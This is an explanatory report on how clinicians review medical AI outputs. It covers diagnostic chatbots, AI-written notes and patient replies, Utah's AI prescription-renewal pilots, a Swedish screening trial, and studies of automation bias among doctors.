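In the study, trained actors played patients in 60 written scenarios. Each actor performed the same scenario three times by text chat: once with AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career primary care physicians, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant from a group of 10 each. All the clinicians had to follow AMIE's rule against giving advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed the notes and messages without knowing who had done the interview, and a separate group of physicians rated the results.

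| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first (graded by software) | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Overall quality after oversight rated favorably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Patient message authorized, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |

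AMIE's interviews also covered 64.2% of the warning signs that examiners had listed for each case, more than either human group. Its notes contained false details at a rate of 12.5%, close to the 14.3% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants and below the 21% for early-career physicians. The researchers found that the reviewing physicians consistently corrected these details.

The physicians' edits improved the diagnosis less. They improved AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. When they edited the human groups' work, they improved the list in 12 scenarios for the early-career physicians and 10 for the others. The formula predicts this pattern when a draft is already good, because the reviewer has fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to make worse. The results don't prove that review does harm, since the reviewing physicians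 had no special training for the task and may have disagreed with the raters about the best answer. Vedadi and colleagues also point out that weak drafts have more room to improve.

Reviewing an AMIE case took a physician about 40% less time than a full text consultation. This is a rough estimate, because the consultation times came from an earlier study with different physicians. The reviewing physicians spent slightly longer on AMIE's cases than on the human groups' cases, probably because AMIE wrote longer notes. In interviews, they said reviewing and editing took considerable effort.

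Actors can present the same case to each group, but they have a script and a known diagnosis. Real patients may forget a drug they take or mention the important symptom last. The reviewing physicians could not contact the patient themselves, though they might in practice, and some wanted more ways to arrange urgent care. The comparison also favored AMIE because Google had built it for this way of working, while the clinicians had to hold back the advice they would usually give and had not been trained to do so. The study therefore supports delayed review as a workable arrangement for AI, but it does not show that AMIE interviews patients better than clinicians do in ordinary practice.

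### The same system with real patients

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a later version of AMIE with 100 patients at a primary care practice in Boston. Each patient had already booked an urgent care visit and chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. This version did discuss possible diagnoses with patients. Their clinicians received the transcript and a summary before the visit.

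Because the patients were real, a physician watched every conversation live through a shared screen. The physician had to stop the chat if anyone was in immediate danger, AMIE was causing the patient serious distress, its advice might do harm, or the patient asked to end the session. None of the 100 conversations met any of these conditions. The physicians stepped in with remarks three times, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming.

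With only 100 patients, the true rate could be about three stops in every 100 conversations. The practice had also excluded emergencies, pregnancies and mental health complaints, and patients had to be able to use a computer rather than a phone. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether AMIE improved care.

AMIE's list included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who attended their visit, and ranked it first for 55. These figures may be slightly too high because, for 52 patients, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, and it rested on the judgment of a clinician who may have read AMIE's suggestions. Independent physicians who compared treatment plans without knowing who had written them found AMIE's about as appropriate and safe as the clinicians', but less practical and less cost-effective.

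In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians said they hadn't had a chance to look at AMIE's transcript or summary before the visit. No survey came back for the other 38 patients. Not seeing this material beforehand mattered little in Boston, because every patient still saw a clinician who could start afresh. In the guardrailed system, the physician's review is the only expert check on the plan, so the software has to hold the plan back until that review is done. The software can record that a physician signed off, but not how carefully they read the case.

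### Errors in AI-written notes

AI scribes already depend on this kind of review, since a clinician signs every note. Physicians in the Davis pilot rated drafts from their own visits, usually within a few hours, so they could have missed anything they had forgotten.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked notes against transcripts instead. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors. Two models from different developers then examined each important candidate, under instructions to reject it if the note could reasonably be defended, and a third model settled their disagreements. By this strict standard, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error.

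Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations, although the consultations were by telephone. One note listed an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain, although the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible. A doctor who believed that note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. In another consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but two of the scribes recorded that the splint had been applied.

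The scribes had no access to a patient record, so they sometimes invented a name, sex or date that a hospital's system would normally supply. Without those errors, the share of faulty notes falls to 24.8%.

The figure depends even more on how strictly someone checks. Fox and colleagues had one of the same models check 115 of the notes as an informal reader would before signing them, and the share with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. The clinicians who checked samples of the results leaned toward this looser standard for what counts as an error. One upheld 20 of the 21 confirmed errors they saw and another upheld all 12, but they also judged all 13 of the rejected errors they saw to be genuine. Either the strict count is too low, or clinicians tend to accept any error pointed out to them.

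Published rates differ so much partly because they count different things. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Asgari and colleagues, in which 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47%. They also found that 3.45% of transcript sentences contained something the note had wrongly omitted. These rates are far lower than 31.3%, but they are percentages of sentences, not notes. If every note had 30 sentences and each sentence independently had a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, about 36% of notes would contain at least one. The real figure would be lower if hallucinations tend to occur together in the same notes.

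Clinicians' notes have errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's study that found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), reports that all 98 clinician-written notes in its audit differed from the transcript in some important way. A hospital that wants to know whether a scribe makes its records less accurate should therefore audit some clinician-written notes by the same standard as the scribe's.

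Because errors are common in drafts, even mediocre review is worthwhile. If 31.3% of drafts are faulty, and a clinician fully corrects 30% of those but introduces errors into 1% of the good ones, 22.6% of the signed notes will be faulty. If the clinician instead corrects 90% of the faulty drafts and still introduces errors into 1% of the good ones, the figure falls to 3.8%. Fox and colleagues did not measure how many errors clinicians catch before signing, so the true rate for signed notes could fall inside or outside this range.

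The dangerous errors in AI-drafted notes may be in sections that clinicians check less closely. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that clinicians edit most heavily in the assessment and plan, where they set out their reasoning. Some use the AI only for the sections they trust. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, however, the largest group of errors concerned allergies and medications (111 of the 618 confirmed findings). The two papers studied different notes, so this mismatch may not exist at every hospital. But requiring a separate check of the allergies, drugs and doses, and of any examination the note describes, would take little effort.

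### Draft replies to patients

With messages, the doctor also has to consider whether editing the draft takes longer than writing a reply. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, studied this question at Dartmouth using 146,000 conversations from a rural health system's patient portal. They trained models on about 144,000 of these and tested the models on sets of 100 to 300 messages each, comparing the AI's draft with a clinician's reply.

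Their method estimates how much text a clinician would have to add and delete to turn the AI's draft into the reply the clinician wanted. For example, if the ideal reply has 10 sentences and the draft has 20, of which four match, the clinician must delete 16 sentences and write six. Precision, the share of the draft worth keeping, is 4/20, or 20%. Recall, the share of the ideal reply already in the draft, is 4/10, or 40%. The harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.2 × 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.4), is about 27%, which the researchers interpret as the expected reduction in editing work.

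The best models scored 25–26%, slightly above the 24% that the researchers found when they used one clinician's reply as a draft for another. Clinicians evidently differ a great deal in what they tell patients, and much of the editing therefore reflects preference rather than error. For this reason, Seegmiller and colleagues recommend adapting models to individual clinicians.

Some of the differences were substantive. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special training or instructions did so in only 2%. Those models offered a medical assessment in 89% of their drafts, compared with 34% for clinicians. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took an acid reflux drug and wrote about constant nausea. The draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician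 asked whether she could be pregnant. A physician who only checked the draft for false statements could have missed the possibility of pregnancy, because the advice about diet was not obviously wrong.

The study did not measure time, and no clinician used the drafts to answer live messages. Its score also gives deleting a sentence the same weight as writing one, although deleting is usually faster once the clinician has read the sentence. The 25–26% reduction in edits therefore does not show that doctors save a quarter of their time. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guesses that a draft would help much only if doctors had to edit less than 30% of it. He thinks that editing 75% could take longer than starting from scratch.

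*Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (Lee, 2025) describes a pilot of a drafting tool at Ohio State University that began with six primary care clinicians and used GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date. Two clinicians dropped out, and the other four voted unanimously against adopting the tool because reviewing its drafts added to their mental workload. Two physicians later assessed 201 of the drafts and found only strengths in 26.4%, only weaknesses in 27.4% and a mixture in the rest. Newer models should do better, but uneven quality limits the time any drafting tool can save, because doctors have to read every draft to find out which ones are ready to send.

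### Too few reviewers

Some hospital leaders doubt that clinicians can review every AI output. Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge* reports on an April 2026 panel discussion. Sri Adusumalli, chief health information officer at Penn Medicine, said that people are "terrible" at watching over algorithms and that there are too few of them to do it. Michael Pfeffer, his counterpart at Stanford Health Care, said that a human check on every output is neither feasible nor always necessary, since physicians who trust an AI summary will not verify each citation.

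The objection is stronger for some tools than for others. A scribe's draft replaces a note the doctor would otherwise have to write. *For the record* reports that editing a draft took an average of 4.5 minutes in a simulation, so a doctor who needs eight minutes to write a note would still save time. But software that searches old scans for missed disease creates new work. Jefferson Health built such a tool for a year's worth of MRI scans, and its chief digital officer said the team was too small to handle the results. Stanford tries to calculate beforehand how many more specialists a tool would require, so that it can expand the clinic or decline the tool.

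Pfeffer's answer to the shortage is to keep people for the points where an output leads to action. If software detects that a hospital patient is deteriorating from a lack of fluids, for example, a clinician still has to give the fluids. The formula shows what a hospital could gain by concentrating its reviewers in this way. Suppose it has 1,000 outputs, 100 of which could seriously affect a patient, and 500 minutes of reviewers' time. It could spend 30 seconds on every output or five minutes on each of the 100. Assume that 5% of outputs in both groups are wrong, that a quick look catches 30% of errors and a careful one 90%, and that reviewers spoil 1% of the correct outputs they see:

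| Errors remaining | Quick check of all 1,000 | Careful check of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Among the 100 consequential outputs | 4.45 | 1.45 |
| Among the other 900 | 40.05 | 45 |
| Total | 44.5 | 46.45 |

The total barely changes, but the number of dangerous errors falls by two-thirds. The catch rates are assumptions, and the advantage would disappear if a five-minute review caught no more errors than a 30-second one. Even so, the example is a good argument against spreading reviewers' time evenly across all outputs.

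It is harder to decide which outputs are consequential before anyone has read them. A hospital can sort them by type, sending every new prescription to a pharmacist and leaving appointment reminders unreviewed. It can also let the software refer cases it can't handle. ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India, passes questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. But referral only works if the software detects the problem, and it may not flag a false aspirin allergy in an otherwise routine note. Sorting by content is safer for notes, because a clinician can check the drugs and allergies in every note and skim the rest of the text. For outputs that no one reads individually, staff can at least review a sample to estimate how often they are wrong.

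## Letting AI act without review of every case

With sampled review, experts check only a chosen share of outputs, usually after they have taken effect. This saves most of the reviewers' time, but an error outside the sample reaches the patient unless something else stops it. Utah is moving in stages toward sampled review of software that renews prescriptions. A Swedish breast screening trial took a smaller step by removing one of the two human readers for most women.

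### What the Utah software may do

Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors, started using AI to renew prescriptions for Utah residents around the beginning of 2026. State and federal laws technically don't allow this, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah agreed not to enforce its own rules during a 12-month trial, and the FDA has signaled that it does not plan to intervene.

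The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how Doctronic's software can renew prescriptions. Despite the word "draft", all the parties signed it in October 2025. A patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The software compares the prescription with records from Surescripts, a national network for prescription data. It then asks the patient what the drug is for and whether it is working, as well as about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the software can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose.

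The agreement covers about 190 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma, as well as birth control pills. It excludes controlled substances and injectables, so the software can't renew opioid painkillers or insulin. It does permit some drugs with serious risks, such as apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state's AI office wrote that the list leaves out drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the list includes the diabetes drug metformin, and the office notes in the same memo that kidney tests are relevant to that drug.

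The software must pass a case to a physician if the patient's information conflicts, Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, or the patient may have a complication from the drug. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and refer it to a Doctronic physician. But a patient who forgets to mention a recent kidney diagnosis may give answers that look routine.

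### Three phases of review

The agreement reduces physician review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals, each month |

Published accounts disagree about the first phase. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that physicians check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would mean at least 2,250 reviews because the drug list has at least nine classes. The signed agreement requires reviews for only the first 250 patients in total and does not mention classes. If each patient renewed one drug, that would average fewer than two reviews per drug. The AI office can amend the terms in writing, so it may have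 agreed to more reviews later.

The second phase has caused similar confusion. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, physicians will sample 10% of cases, but the agreement requires them to review every decision and sets no deadline. If a physician finds a dangerous drug interaction after six weeks, it may be too late to warn the patient, who could have finished a 30-day supply.

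Utah says Doctronic must treat 250 patients and show consistent safety to complete the first phase, but the agreement sets no minimum score. For a later pilot with a company called Legion, however, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement between physicians and AI in the first 250 requests and more than 99% in the next 1,000.

### The first five months

The state published results in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and 69% of the escalations. For every 1,000 requests, these rates give:

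| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI escalated the case | 193 | 87 | 280 |

In the 87 cases, the physician thought the software had been too cautious. The AI office welcomed that caution in a new system, although unnecessary escalations delay care and take up physicians' time. In the 65 cases, which matter more for safety, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before renewing the drug. Without review before release, those prescriptions would have gone straight to the pharmacy.

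Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases. When one of them asked for more information, a second physician looked at the case and usually thought the request unnecessary. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two physicians approved the renewal in 97% of cases. But the second physician apparently saw only the disputed cases, so this second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A second physician might also have objected to some of the approved renewals. Neither 91% nor 97% would meet the standard Utah set for Legion, though the two pilots may measure agreement differently.

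A physician's agreement with the AI also does not prove that a renewal was correct. The physicians relied on information the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a symptom, they could make the same mistake. Alan Smith, who chairs the state's medical licensing board, warned at its May meeting that patients may leave out part of their medical history, intentionally or not (Utah Medical Board, *Meeting Minutes*, 2026). The physicians were judging a decision the AI had already made, which can encourage automation bias. The published agreement rates do not measure what happened to patients after they took the drugs.

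*Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah slide presentation for the licensing board, reports that physicians agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. This suggests that the AI's decisions are not unusual, but it is weaker evidence that they are safe.

Doctronic had little direct evidence before the launch. Its best-known figure, that the AI's treatment plans matched clinicians' plans 99.2% of the time, comes from a study of 500 urgent care cases rather than prescription renewals. The company's founders co-wrote the study.

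After about three months, the AI office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had reviewed the cases where its software and physicians disagreed and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

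The state has since started an independent evaluation, which should show whether physicians outside the company reach the same conclusions. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news article from October, reports that physicians still had to approve every renewal.

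### What a clean record can show

If physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be above zero. A common shortcut, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of cases to give a 95% upper bound, which here is 3/250, or 1.2%. If 1.2% of renewals contained a serious error, the chance of finding none in 250 would be 0.988^250, or about 5%, and at higher error rates that chance would be even smaller.

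An error rate at the 1.2% upper bound could still cause a lot of harm, since a service issuing 100,000 renewals a year would make 1,200 serious errors. If each of the 1,250 patients in the first two phases had one renewal and physicians found no serious errors, the upper bound would fall to 0.24%, or 240 serious errors a year at the same volume.

This calculation assumes that the reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only 30%, the bound after 250 clean reviews is 3/(250 × 0.3), or 4%. The calculation also gives an average across all the drugs. If only five of the 250 patients took rivaroxaban, their clean reviews could not rule out an error rate as high as 45% for that drug. A major software update would make the earlier reviews less informative, so the count should then start again.

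Sampling has a different weakness because it leaves most errors unreviewed. At an error rate of 0.5%, 2,000 renewals contain ten errors on average. A 10% sample, or 200 renewals, would include about one of them, leaving nine unreviewed. With a 5% sample, physicians would see about one error for every 4,000 renewals processed.

Those figures are averages, and a sample of 200 has a 37% chance of containing no errors. Physicians would need to sample about 600 renewals to have a 95% chance of including at least one error. By then the service would have issued 6,000 renewals, with about 30 errors among them.

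A small sample also makes it slower to detect that a system has become worse. If the error rate doubled to 1%, physicians would expect to find two errors in 200 renewals instead of one. But even at the old rate, they would find two or more about 26% of the time. A single month with two errors would therefore be weak evidence of a decline, and waiting for stronger evidence would expose more patients to the higher error rate.

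Physicians can get more from the same number of reviews by checking risky drugs more often. If 100 of the 2,000 renewals are for blood thinners, a random 10% sample will include only about ten of them. Physicians could instead check all 100, along with a random 100 of the other 1,900. To estimate the overall error rate, they would have to count each error found in the random 100 as 19 errors.

The Doctronic agreement also provides for a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and for an AI model to review every conversation. The software has already flagged the escalated cases, so studying them won't reveal errors in the cases it didn't flag. The AI reviewer covers those too, but it may have the same weaknesses as the system it checks. Physicians still need to review a random sample of the renewals that weren't escalated.

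### The dispute over the pilot

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it was live. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical assessment, and that patients who keep renewing a drug without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

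The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every renewal decision, and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. They also criticized the board for writing its letter outside a public meeting. The board unanimously ratified the letter at its May meeting.

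The state's answer is convincing for the first phase, when a suspension would have removed little risk, but the physicians' objections apply mainly to the later phases. The American College of Physicians opposes letting AI approve renewals unless a physician reviews them at the time. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warns that human review will become "episodic rather than continuous". John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk, because medicine also depends on "judgment, context, and accountability".

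Automatic renewal could also reduce contact between patients and their doctors. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, points out in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) that physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for checkups. Doctronic does not alert a patient's own doctor to a renewal. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the company leaves this to patients but sends the renewal to Surescripts, where doctors with connected record systems can look it up. A doctor who doesn't look might never learn why a patient had stopped coming in.

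The state's main argument is that the software would improve access to care. In its May memo, the AI office cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and notes that new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. It also compares the software with ordinary practice rather than with an ideal doctor. Clinicians often approve refill requests from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense some emergency refills without a prescriber's approval.

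The office acknowledges the limits of this comparison. A local pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Doctronic's software can do neither, and it treats long-term conditions, for which past records are especially important.

The company makes broader claims. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medication as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that difficulty getting prescriptions accounts for about 30% of the problem. Even if correct, these figures do not show how many deaths faster renewals would prevent. Becker's reports that his co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, has called the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor". The published results cannot support that claim because they do not compare the AI's renewals with those of doctors working without it.

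The dispute led to stronger safeguards. In May, the AI office recommended that Doctronic let patients choose between retrieving their medical record and having a free telehealth visit, or decline both. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, from the list. For blood thinners, it wanted screening for signs of bleeding before every renewal, a physician visit after about 90 days, and current laboratory results on file. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state has since dropped two drugs from the list.

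### From two readers to one in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial reduced human review without removing it, and measured the effect on patients. In the AI group, one radiologist read each mammogram that the software gave a risk score of 1 to 9, and two read each one with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score and decided which women to recall for more tests.

| | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
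|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

An interval cancer is a cancer that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result but before the next scheduled screening. The rate of these cancers is a useful test of lighter review because an increase could mean that radiologists were missing more cancers.

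The researchers mainly tested whether AI-supported reading was no worse than ordinary reading, which they defined in advance as an interval-cancer rate no more than 20% higher. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI group met the standard. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the difference could be due to chance.

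Some of the 76 extra cancers found in the AI group might never have harmed the women, so the benefit of finding them is less certain than the 44% reduction in reading work. The trial also cannot show which effects came from removing a reader and which came from the software marking suspicious areas. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the results do not justify leaving any of them to AI alone.

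MASAI provides much stronger evidence for lighter review than the Utah pilot does. The MASAI trial assigned women at random and tracked who developed cancer, while Utah's main measure so far is whether Doctronic's physicians agree with the company's software. A comparable trial of prescription renewals would assign patients at random to the AI or to usual care, then compare missed doses, emergency visits and hospital stays. Because serious harm from a renewal is probably rare, the trial would need far more than the 1,250 patients in Utah's first two phases.

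### How AI might earn more authority

Utah is already extending its approach to cover new prescriptions. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe eight topical acne treatments. HealthDay reports that a physician will review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before release and for the next 400 in weekly batches after release. After that, a physician will check at least 10% each month.

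If 100 reviews found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would still be about 3%. That rate would be alarming for a blood thinner, but it is easier to accept for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Nolla also met with the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

Utah approved two other pilots at the same time. August AI will renew prescriptions for stable adults, and Expect Fitness will use AI to plan pelvic floor therapy, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Both companies need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. This requirement is a better safeguard than a patient count alone because regulators have to judge whether the results are good enough.

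The AI office has about 40 more proposals to consider, and it has presented the licensing board with four possible long-term models. AI could work under a physician's supervision, it could gain authority through structured clinical trials, or regulators could focus on monitoring each system throughout its lifecycle. The fourth and most ambitious model resembles a medical license. The FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor the AI through a "digital residency", and the licensing division could later take action against it.

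Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, also favors a licensing framework, according to TechTarget. A doctor's license covers a wide range of work because medical training is broad, but software's success at renewing blood pressure prescriptions is little evidence that it can diagnose chest pain. Mello also warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes major changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the tool first received. A license for AI would therefore need to name the permitted tasks and software version, and require new tests after a major update.

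In January 2025, Representative David Schweikert introduced the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238), a federal bill that would let AI qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs. The AI would need authorization from the state where it prescribes and approval, clearance or authorization from the FDA, a federal check that the Utah pilots lack. The bill does not specify how many prescriptions a physician must review before or after the AI starts prescribing, so states and the FDA would have to decide.

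## Why reviewers miss convincing errors, and which displays help

When researchers plant errors in AI advice, doctors often miss them, even after a course in how AI fails. Developers have tried to help doctors catch these errors by showing sources, explanations or confidence ratings beside the AI's answer. Some of these displays improve clinicians' decisions, while others may mainly make the answer more persuasive.

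### Why errors get through

Bad human writing often has visible flaws, such as a misspelled drug name or an unfinished sentence, that make the reader slow down. A language model writes false sentences as smoothly as true ones, which NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* calls a "fluency trap". Sarah Preum, who worked on the Dartmouth study of patient messages, told Patient Care Online that AI can "sound like a doctor but not think like one". Digital Health Insights, a health technology news site, describes an experiment in which lay readers rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers. Doctors know far more than lay readers, but if an AI invents a patient's allergy and describes it smoothly, the wording won't alert them either.

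Checking also takes time. A doctor can read "continue your current dose" in a second, but must open the patient's record to confirm the dose. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a paper on medical question answering, notes that professionals may not have time to compare an AI's answer with its sources. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that AI drafts saved clinicians at New York University about 20 seconds per reply. Checking the record once could take that long.

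Reviewers have to read some drafts that nobody will send. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a large health system in New York City. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response, and the professionals used 19.4% of the drafts.

A record of correct advice also lowers reviewers' vigilance. If a doctor reviews 20 drafts a day and 2% contain a serious error, the doctor will encounter one about every two and a half days. A doctor who catches only a third of these errors will notice one about every seven or eight days, so the software will seem three times as reliable as it is, which makes later errors easier to miss.

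### How far experience protects reviewers

The best-known experiment on automation bias in medicine dates from 2023, before most doctors had used a language model at work. As Sánchez recounts, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to build credibility, then gave wrong ones for 12 of the next 40 images. The table shows how often radiologists chose the right category:

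| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the suggestion was correct, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would have seen little benefit from experience. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still chose the wrong category more than half the time.

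These figures should not be used to predict errors in a real screening program. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate, and no patient depended on the answers. Choosing the exact category is also harder than deciding whether to recall a woman for more tests. Because every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, the experiment cannot show how much those suggestions contributed to the later errors.

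A smaller study found that experience gave more protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Some scans showed a harmless variation that the AI had marked as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as clearly unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false alarm on the screen. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With only nine readers, one unusually stubborn or suggestible person could have changed the result for a whole group.

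In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images, a task with no simple right or wrong answer. The experts judged 20 images alone, then again with AI at least two weeks later. Each time, they judged half of the images under time pressure. AI improved their estimates overall, but in about 7% of consultations, an expert gave up an accurate estimate after seeing an inaccurate one from the AI.

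Researchers can measure how far someone moves toward advice on a numerical scale with a figure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight given to the AI's advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the pathologist ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its figure. A weight of 0.5 is sensible if the two estimates are independent and about equally accurate, because their average will usually be closer to the truth than either alone.

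Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's figure influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own unaided estimate. Time pressure increased the AI's influence. Experts under time pressure did not abandon accurate estimates more often, but when they did abandon one, they ended up further from the truth. Experts relied less on the AI if they were more experienced or had been more confident in their unaided estimates.

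### Trained physicians given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan that tested whether physicians who had studied AI's weaknesses could still be misled. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. In the summer of 2025, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult their usual references and recommendations from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. Half of the physicians received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

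Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the group offered unaltered advice and 76.1% in the other group. Participants could choose whether to look at ChatGPT's advice, and about 70% of each group did, according to NEJM Clinician.

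The average probably understates the harm done by each wrong recommendation, because both groups had sound advice for three of the cases. If the groups did equally well on those, the difference on the other three would have been about 28 points.

The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so although the physicians who saw faulty advice did worse than those who saw sound advice, they may not have done worse than they would have alone.

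Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu, who study how doctors reach diagnoses, raise the more basic objection that wrong information from any source would mislead physicians. A textbook misprint or a confident senior colleague might do so just as easily. The trial compared wrong advice with sound advice, both from ChatGPT, so it cannot rule this out. To test the objection, researchers could give two groups the same wrong diagnosis and tell one that it came from software and the other that it came from a specialist.

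The term "automation bias" implies that people give machines special trust. The objection that plausible content misleads doctors whatever its source is a convincing criticism of the term. It is less reassuring about safety, because wrong advice from an AI harms the patient even if a textbook could have caused the same mistake. But it does affect the choice of remedy. If the objection is right, general warnings about AI will probably help less than evidence that lets doctors judge the particular case.

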